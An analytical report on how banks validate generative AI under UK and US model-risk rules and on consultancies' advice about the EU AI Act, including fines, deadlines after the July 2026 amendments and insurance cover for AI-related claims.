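If a bank uses a large language model to summarise borrowers' files for its credit committee, validators can deal with the model's varying outputs by running each file several times.

Errors are easier to identify in a model that predicts loan defaults, because the borrower either repays or doesn't, than in AI-written summaries. Two good analysts would summarise a 40-page file differently, and both could be fine. Validators therefore have to define an error before they can count any, such as leaving out a loan condition that the borrower has broken. People then have to grade the summaries, and they will sometimes disagree.

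The underlying model also usually belongs to a vendor. The bank can't inspect its training data or judge most of its design, and the vendor may replace it. Banks have bought other models for years without seeing the code, and they can partly compensate by checking the results. This works well for a credit score but less well for summaries, which are hard to grade.

### What banks told Oliver Wyman

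On 9 October 2025, Oliver Wyman held a roundtable with senior heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies. According to its summary, early AI experiments had exposed gaps in how banks classify, list, monitor and validate AI systems. Banks had run many disconnected pilots, and participants recommended grouping similar uses. They also said many vendors and development teams came from outside banking and didn't know its processes or compliance expectations.

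Participants wanted controls to depend on how AI is used, with much stricter ones for systems that make high-risk decisions than for low-risk productivity tools. As with inventories, this works only if banks look at each use, not just each product.

Participants also disagreed about what counts as a model. A grammar checker may fall outside the definition, while other AI systems fall partly inside it, which leaves banks unsure who should monitor them. Oliver Wyman's summary mentions "incentives to classify or de-classify". One incentive to declassify a tool is that it may then need none of the documentation, validation and monitoring that a model requires. Participants reported hiring significantly more staff to handle the growing number of models and calculations under UK rules.

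Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026) provides outside evidence that banks respond to this incentive. It reports that most banks skipped validation for Microsoft Copilot and similar applications by classifying them as productivity tools. That is reasonable for a grammar checker, but it becomes a problem when staff find more important uses and nobody revisits the classification. A bank could reduce this problem by letting its model risk team, rather than the tool's owner, classify the tool, and by reviewing the classification whenever the use changes.

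Oliver Wyman also surveyed "10+" global systemically important banks, the roughly 30 banks whose failure could most damage the world's financial system. Oliver Wyman's *Model Risk Management* forum page gives their current priorities:

| Priority | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Expand the scope of MRM to AI, other new model types and more non-models | 100% |
| Get more from existing resources, for example by simplifying work | 92% |
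| Use more AI tools to support validators | 92% |
| Improve the quality of validation | 66% |

The figures would fit a sample of twelve banks, with 92% being eleven and 66% being eight. One different answer would then move a figure by about eight points. The banks also chose to take part, and those with ambitious model risk programmes may have been more willing to answer. Oliver Wyman gives no date or method for the survey, so it is a rough indication of what some very large banks want and little guide to smaller ones.

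Still, the answers suggest that these banks expect to cover more systems without a matching increase in staff. Less common answers included validating less often and outsourcing more. AI tools could help validators, for instance by generating thousands of test questions, but the tools also need checking. If the same language model writes summaries and grades them, it may miss its own mistakes.

Both exercises point to work that Oliver Wyman sells, and the roundtable summary ends with the contact details of two of its consultants. The participants spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check how many of them held each view.

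### How Oliver Wyman tests NewsTrack

*Controlling and Validating (Generative) Artificial Intelligence for Oliver Wyman’s NewsTrack Pipeline*, an Oliver Wyman case study on the UK government's website, describes the validation of the firm's system for predicting defaults, fraud, credit downgrades and similar events from the news. NewsTrack uses language models. When it raises a warning, it also shows the news items responsible and describes the themes behind the prediction.

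Take an invented headline, "Harlow Foods misses bond payment after lenders reject new terms", and suppose that NewsTrack responds with a 60% chance of default. The main tests would work roughly like this:

| Test | Applied to Harlow | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-time test | Build the system on news up to 2024, then test it on Harlow and other companies in 2025 | The system learned quirks of the older data, or is too simple to find real patterns |
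| Masking or swapping names | Change "Harlow Foods" to "Company A" or "Danby Foods" | The score depends on the company's name |
| Rewording with the same meaning | "Harlow Foods fails to pay bondholders as lenders refuse revised terms" | The score depends on particular words |
| Changing the sampling settings | Generate the explanation with more and with less randomness | The stated reasons change by chance |

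If changing the name Harlow to Danby lowered the score from 60% to 20%, the system would be relying on something it had learned about Harlow. That information might be useful, but a bank that thought it was buying an analysis of today's news would want to know that the score depended on it.

Oliver Wyman also varies how finely the system divides the news into themes. Themes explain very little if they are too narrow, such as one for each missed payment, or too broad, such as one for all bad news.

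These are good tests, though each has a weakness. An out-of-time test can be too easy for a system built on a language model, because the model may have trained on later articles about the companies that failed. Masking the names helps, but a distinctive detail can still identify a company. A person needs to check any rewording, since "delays bond payment" sounds close to "misses bond payment" but may describe a company still within its grace period. An explanation that stays the same under every sampling setting can still be wrong.

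The firm acknowledges that the tests are specific to NewsTrack's use and may need adjusting for other systems, and that the explanations don't completely solve the black-box problem. A bigger limitation for a prospective buyer is that the case study contains no results. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies default and NewsTrack flags 50 companies, including 8 of the 10. It would have caught 80% of the defaults, but 42 of its 50 warnings would be false alarms. That might satisfy a bank that only reads up on flagged companies, but not one that cuts their credit. The case study also doesn't describe any validators from outside the firm.

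NewsTrack is easier to validate than most generative AI because its results can be checked against whether a company eventually defaults. Practitioners discuss harder cases on RiskBOWl, Oliver Wyman's forum for risk professionals. The posts are anonymous, all appear under the same placeholder name, and some of the writers seem to be consultants, so the posts are opinions rather than evidence. In one post in *GenAI validations for banking MRM*, User 953 writes that automated tests "can only capture a small fraction of what can go wrong". The writer's teams also have people try prepared and new prompts and judge the answers. These checks have found answers that were technically correct but came from the wrong files, and problems with a new file format that no test covered yet.

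Another post compares the spread of vaguely specified AI applications to the many spreadsheets that nobody understood around 2008. It recommends that banks define each application's use and tests at the start. A third post gives a minimum standard for validation: "Either it doesn’t matter when it gets something wrong, or you’ll catch it." This rule is useful as long as the bank also tests whether its staff catch the errors.

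### The rules in the UK and the US

The UK's rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks and other firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement's five principles cover identifying and tiering models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk.

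SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the US guidance because the output can be qualitative, so a written summary of a credit file could qualify. The PRA also expects banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations that don't count as models, which explains some of the extra work that the roundtable participants complained about. The PRA (2025) told banks that its expectations cover all model types, including those that use AI. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that in February 2026 members were still discussing how SS1/23 applies to AI systems.

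The industry seems content with the current flexible rules. Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the UK finance minister in a 2026 letter that most participants in the Bank's AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. But firms usually like flexible rules, so their support is weak evidence that the rules work.

The US, by contrast, has loosened its guidance. From 2011 its main guidance was SR 11-7, which examiners treated almost as law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. SR 26-2, which replaced it on 17 April 2026, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

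A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, but banks have to work out suitable controls for generative and agentic systems themselves. This distinction can be hard to apply to systems such as NewsTrack. Its default predictions look like the output of an ordinary model, but generative AI writes the explanations, so a US bank would have to decide whether to treat them as one system or two.

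The US agencies promised to request public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC (2026) said in April that the request would come "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described it as still planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Oliver Wyman does not appear to have published a response to SR 26-2, although the new guidance affects many of the banks it advises.

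Examiners are already asking banks about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become part of routine examinations. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

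The OCC's November framework for examiners, which applies mostly to generative and agentic AI, fills some of the gap. It assesses risk by the consequences of failure and how much a system can do by itself, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The OCC wrote the framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed and approved it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some model risk principles may still be useful for these systems, but banks may adapt how often and how independently they test. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

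### Whether banks should validate generative AI anyway

Many bankers think banks shouldn't validate foundation models, the general-purpose models behind tools such as Copilot. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model". Under SR 11-7, validators had to assess whether a model's theory was sound and test the model against past outcomes, and neither is easy with a vendor's language model that has many uses. Validation also takes time, and these bankers worry more about falling behind competitors.

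At least two large US banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, were validating generative AI by default before SR 26-2 came out. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues in a March 2026 paper that banks should formally classify both the generative system and the applications built on it as models and validate them before use. Sharma says the proposal is based on testing but, citing confidentiality, has not published the results, so other banks can't judge how well it works.

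The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sharma agrees that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense and mainly wants banks to find and manage the risks of invented facts and opaque reasoning. The sceptics are right that a bank can't establish that a language model is reliable for everything, but it can test whether the model is reliable enough for a specific job.

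To test the credit summaries, validators could take 300 files that each contain a broken loan condition and count how many summaries leave it out. If 6 do, the estimated failure rate is 2%, and the true rate for similar files is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. This works even if the wording of the summaries varies. The test doesn't measure other kinds of error, and the bank would have to repeat it when the vendor changes the model, but the credit committee would know far more than if the bank had called the system a productivity tool and skipped the test.

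Sharma also wants a library of approved prompts and a person who reviews the output, which he calls "the single most important control". But *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important. A reviewer who reads 50 summaries may find one omission or none, and will be tempted to skim the next 50. The roundtable participants sensibly proposed monitoring the people as well as the model. A bank could add summaries with known omissions to the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. If they catch half, a 2% failure rate becomes 1%, and the bank can decide whether that is good enough for lending.

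## The EU AI Act: advice to businesses and insurers

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and much of the firm's recent advice on AI governance in Europe is about complying with it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and several of the firm's statements about it don't match the amended text.

### Risk classes and roles

Guides to the Act usually sort AI systems into four classes. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring and safety components in some regulated products, are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. For limited-risk systems, such as customer-service chatbots, companies mainly have to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. All other systems are minimal-risk and carry few duties.

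The classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and it must also make clear that it is a chatbot. The class depends on the use, so an assistant that tidies up job adverts may be minimal-risk until a recruiter uses it to rank applicants.

A company's duties depend on its role. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It is a deployer if it uses a system under its own authority. When an employer buys a tool to rank applicants, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own ranking tool on top of a general language model is both, so it also has the provider's much longer list of duties.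 The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

### Marsh's classification service

Marsh's *AI system risk analysis* describes a service based on these classes. Marsh classifies a client's system, compares the client's controls with the Act's requirements for that class, and suggests remedies for any gaps. The client can add a check on other duties, such as those on staff AI literacy.

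This order makes sense because a company can't look for gaps until it knows which duties it has. Classification is also the hardest step to get right now. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out in May, and in mid-August Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, was still advising companies to study them as a draft. Classifications made this year may therefore need reviewing. A consultant also has some reason to choose the higher class when in doubt, since high-risk systems need more work and an adviser is unlikely to be blamed for caution. Clients should therefore ask for the reasoning behind a classification.

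In March 2026, Marsh's page gave 2 August 2026 as the date when most of the Act would apply, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Both dates were correct then, but the July amendments replaced them for high-risk systems. Recruitment tools and other listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, and regulated products until 2 August 2028. A client relying on an old copy of the page would prepare high-risk systems earlier than necessary.

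### The "strategic compass"

In its June 2026 article on the Act, the source of the five steps discussed earlier, Marsh argues that companies should treat the law as a "strategic compass". Many of them bought AI for fear of missing out and ended up with scattered tools and decisions nobody could explain. The Act makes them ask what data a system uses, whether its results are fair and whether a person really oversees it. Marsh wants HR departments to start with the problem and then ask whether AI is the right solution.

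Marsh compares this with the EU Pay Transparency Directive, which requires employers to disclose more about what they pay. Marsh says many employers saw the directive as an administrative burden, but more forward-looking HR teams used it to review their job structures, pay frameworks and internal fairness.

The comparison is plausible. An employer can't report whether it pays equally for equal work until it has decided which jobs are equal, and that is useful to know anyway. Similarly, it can't assign someone to oversee a system without finding out what the system does. But Marsh names no employer that benefited and gives no figures. EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law, about two weeks before the article appeared, so there can't have been much to measure.

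Marsh also calls the Act a "natural filter for unethical or low-quality solutions", which is too generous. Apart from its bans, the Act imposes strict requirements only on high-risk systems, so it would not keep a useless writing assistant off the market.

### The Omnibus and the new deadline

The July amendments are known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mercer's *From strategic compass to supervisory reality*, an undated follow-up to the June article, covers the political agreement of 7 May that preceded them. It presents the agreement as a development since the June article, although the agreement came more than six weeks before that article. Mercer hosts the follow-up on a preview site, so the wording may still change.

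Mercer correctly reports that the high-risk duties for recruitment, credit scoring and biometric systems move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It warns that this is the latest start date, and that the EU could trigger the duties sooner by confirming technical standards 6 to 12 months earlier.

The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets a fixed date of 2 December 2027 and contains no such trigger. Only a new amendment could bring that date forward. Mercer's warning resembles the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), under which the duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest.

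Mercer also leaves out an exemption that makes the deadline less pressing for some companies. If a high-risk system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that keeps redesigning its product will probably lose the exemption, but its customers may not know which update ended it, so they should require the vendor to tell them.

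Companies still have good reason to start now. An inventory can take months, and a three-year software contract signed today will still be running in December 2027. Discrimination and data protection law already apply to recruitment tools, whatever their status under the AI Act. Formal testing against the Act's technical standards can wait, because companies that test before the standards are ready may have to repeat the work. Mercer similarly writes that the Omnibus "bought time for the hardest requirements" but not for inventory, classification and governance.

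However, its statement that "other provisions remain unchanged" is wrong. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists several other changes, including new bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they have to "take measures to support" its development and needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. Mercer, which sells AI literacy courses, tells HR leaders that "mandatory AI literacy training" for all staff who work with AI is an active requirement. The duty is still mandatory, but a training course is only one way to meet it.

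Mercer states that the transparency requirements apply in full from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gave providers of existing generative AI systems until 2 December to mark their output as artificial. That period has ended, so the requirements now apply in full.

### The ECB's letter to banks

Mercer's other argument for urgency is a warning from the European Central Bank. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told the heads of the large banks under ECB supervision that AI can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed. Buch asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. Banks were to patch software faster, improve their monitoring and check their technology suppliers.

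Mercer, which puts the number of banks at 110, calls the letter "the leading edge of a broader regulatory wave". It acknowledges that the letter is based on DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, and should not be read as an extension of the AI Act. But it also lists "active supervisory pressure (ECB/DORA now)" among the reasons to speed up preparation for the AI Act. Responding to the letter and preparing for the AI Act have little in common beyond knowing which systems and suppliers a company has, so a bank could patch every server by October and still use a recruitment tool that discriminates.

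Mercer also makes the letter sound a little more dramatic than it is. It quotes Buch as describing a "long-term, structural change", when she wrote of a "long-term shift". It leaves out that the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so banks could concentrate on the threat. The ECB was setting priorities as a supervisor, which is weak evidence of a general wave of regulation. Mercer gives no example to support its claim that other industries regularly inherit financial rules within "one to two regulatory cycles".

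The letter better supports another Marsh argument, that generative AI is an amplifier. Buch similarly writes that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones.

### An employer with a CV-screening tool

Suppose an EU employer with a turnover of €2 billion buys a tool that ranks 20,000 job applicants a year. The tool is high-risk under the Act, so the vendor, as provider, has to manage the tool's risks, test it and document how it works. The employer's duties as deployer are in *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, and will apply from December 2027 unless the tool is exempt as an older system.

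| Duty | What the employer would do |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Use the tool only for the kinds of job the vendor designed it for |
| Human oversight | Give trained recruiters the time and authority to overrule a ranking |
| Input data | Check that any data it controls, such as its job criteria, are relevant and representative |
| Monitoring | If the tool appears to discriminate, stop using it and tell the vendor and the authority |
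| Records | Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months |
| Notice | Tell applicants about the tool, and tell staff and their representatives before using it on staff |

Applicants also have a right to an explanation. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that a person whom such a decision significantly harms can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer doesn't have to explain the model's internal calculations, and probably couldn't. But if a recruiter simply accepted the ranking, the employer may have no other reason to give, which is a practical argument for having recruiters read the applications.

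Mercer's most useful advice here is to check what the vendor has promised, because the employer will struggle to oversee the tool without the vendor's documentation and bias tests. The employer may also want to run its own bias tests. Comparing men with women raises few problems, but data on ethnicity, religion or health have extra legal protection. The Omnibus now lets deployers use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Mercer doesn't mention this change, although bias testing is one of Marsh's minimum controls.

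If the employer ignored its duties, Article 99 of the Act would cap the fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For this employer, 3% is €60 million. Mercer gives the two figures but omits "whichever is higher", so a reader could take €15 million as the limit. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For smaller companies that meet the EU's size limits, the cap is whichever figure is lower, so one with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million.

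Mercer also omits the higher tier of fines. Banned practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, as Gallagher's *The EU AI Act through a Cyber Risk Transfer Lens* (2025) correctly reports. If the same employer used webcams to infer its employees' emotions, without a medical or safety reason, the maximum would be €140 million. The omission is odd because Mercer names the ban on emotion recognition at work just before giving the lower figures. All these figures are maximums, and the Act requires penalties to be proportionate.

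### Insurers that use AI

Mercer writes that insurance, asset management and payments are "also supervised under the AI Act's high-risk categories" and face similar exposure. This is much too broad for insurance. In *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, identifies one high-risk use specific to the industry, which is assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

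Models that price car insurance or sort claims for storm damage are therefore outside that category. An insurer that ranks job applicants with AI has the same duties as any other employer. Asset management and payments have no category of their own either. A payment company that scores people's credit would be covered, but the Act excludes fraud detection from the credit-scoring category.

Even for life and health insurers, it is unclear which models the Act covers. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuaries, notes that whether insurers' pricing models are covered will depend on the Commission's guidelines. Under the Act, an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce an output. A printed table of premiums by age would probably fall outside that definition, and a machine-learning model trained on past claims would fall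 inside it. Many insurers use models between these two, such as a statistical formula with weights estimated by a computer and approved by an actuary. An insurer that builds such a model itself may be both provider and deployer, so its costs could depend heavily on whether the Act covers the model.

### Silent AI and insurers' clients

An insurer that covers the employer in the example has no duties under the Act for the employer's CV tool, but it may have to pay if rejected applicants sue. The employer's policy for employment claims may cover discrimination without mentioning AI, and the employer and insurer may disagree about whether it covers claims involving the tool. Marsh calls this uncertainty "silent AI".

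The name "silent AI" comes from silent cyber. Marsh uses that term for the gaps in cover that opened after January 2020, when insurers excluded some losses involving technology from ordinary policies. The term more commonly means the earlier uncertainty, when policies didn't mention cyber losses, which insurers addressed by adding the exclusions. The history is still a useful warning, because insurers could respond to silent AI in the same way and leave their clients without cover for some losses.

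Marsh wants insurers to adapt existing policies before creating new ones. A policy that covers injuries or copyright claims should still cover them when AI is involved. This would suit most buyers, because a company with a separate AI policy may find that each insurer expects the other to pay. A clear sentence in the existing policy could prevent that dispute.

Insurers have a reasonable objection. A biased recruiter might unfairly reject a few dozen people, but the tool in the example could do the same to thousands, and other employers may use it too. An insurer that set its price with human recruiters in mind has taken on more risk than it charged for. It could raise the price, limit the amount it pays or, most bluntly, exclude the risk.

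In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Not every insurer will use them, and other policies vary widely. The insurer Chubb advises buyers to ask for the exact wording of every AI exclusion, and to ask whether a policy excludes claims "arising out of" algorithms even if AI was only one cause. Such wording could remove the employer's cover for discrimination claims even if a recruiter made every final decision.

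Chubb expects a policy for employment claims to apply first when AI discriminates in hiring. Directors' liability cover may also apply if people accuse the board of poor oversight, as may the vendor's professional liability cover if the tool was faulty. Chubb sensibly recommends that before renewal, buyers have their broker check how all their policies would apply to a single incident.

### Governance as underwriting evidence

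Marsh notes that underwriters, who decide what to insure and at what price, are asking more questions about AI. It concludes only that robust governance "could become increasingly important" for companies seeking insurance.

Marsh's competitors go further. Rosanes (2026), in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching*, reports research by the broker Willis that companies without documented AI governance now face refusals when they renew their cover. Professional liability policies are also starting to address AI directly, and some insurers require explicit promises about it. The article suggests that some companies have lost cover for this reason, but it gives no number. It also covers the launch of a governance assessment by Aon, another broker, which like Marsh has an interest in clients believing that they need one.

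Gallagher, also a competitor, predicted in October 2025 that underwriters would ask for an AI inventory, bias tests, approval procedures and plans for reverting to an earlier version of a model. A company would collect much of this for the AI Act, so it could use the same records for both purposes.

If the employer promises that a recruiter reviews every ranking, but recruiters review only one in ten, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. The employer would do better to describe what its recruiters actually do, even if that makes the cover more expensive.

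Reporting deadlines are another risk. Discrimination by a CV tool could count as a "serious incident" under the Act, because breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights can qualify. The employer must tell the vendor immediately and then the authorities. Gallagher notes that the vendor generally has at most 15 days to report to the authorities. The insurance policy will have its own deadline for reporting claims, and an employer busy with regulators could miss it and lose cover it had paid for.

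### Whether insurance would pay the fine

Neither of the firm's 2026 articles on the Act discusses whether insurance would pay a fine. According to Gallagher, most cyber policies cover the cost of a regulatory investigation and a legal defence, but cover for the fines themselves is a "patchwork", and the law often forbids insurers to pay them. Each EU country sets its own rules on penalties under the Act, so whether insurance pays may depend on where the fine is imposed. Gallagher expects insurers to be strictest about banned practices. Chubb warns that regulators may seek penalties that no policy can cover.

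The employer should therefore assume that it would pay a €60 million fine itself. Its insurance may still cover its lawyers and any compensation for applicants. It could also ask the vendor to promise reimbursement for losses that the tool causes, as Gallagher recommends, though some countries may not allow reimbursement of fines either. Even a valid promise only helps if the vendor can pay, and a software company with €20 million in annual revenue is unlikely to find €60 million for one customer.
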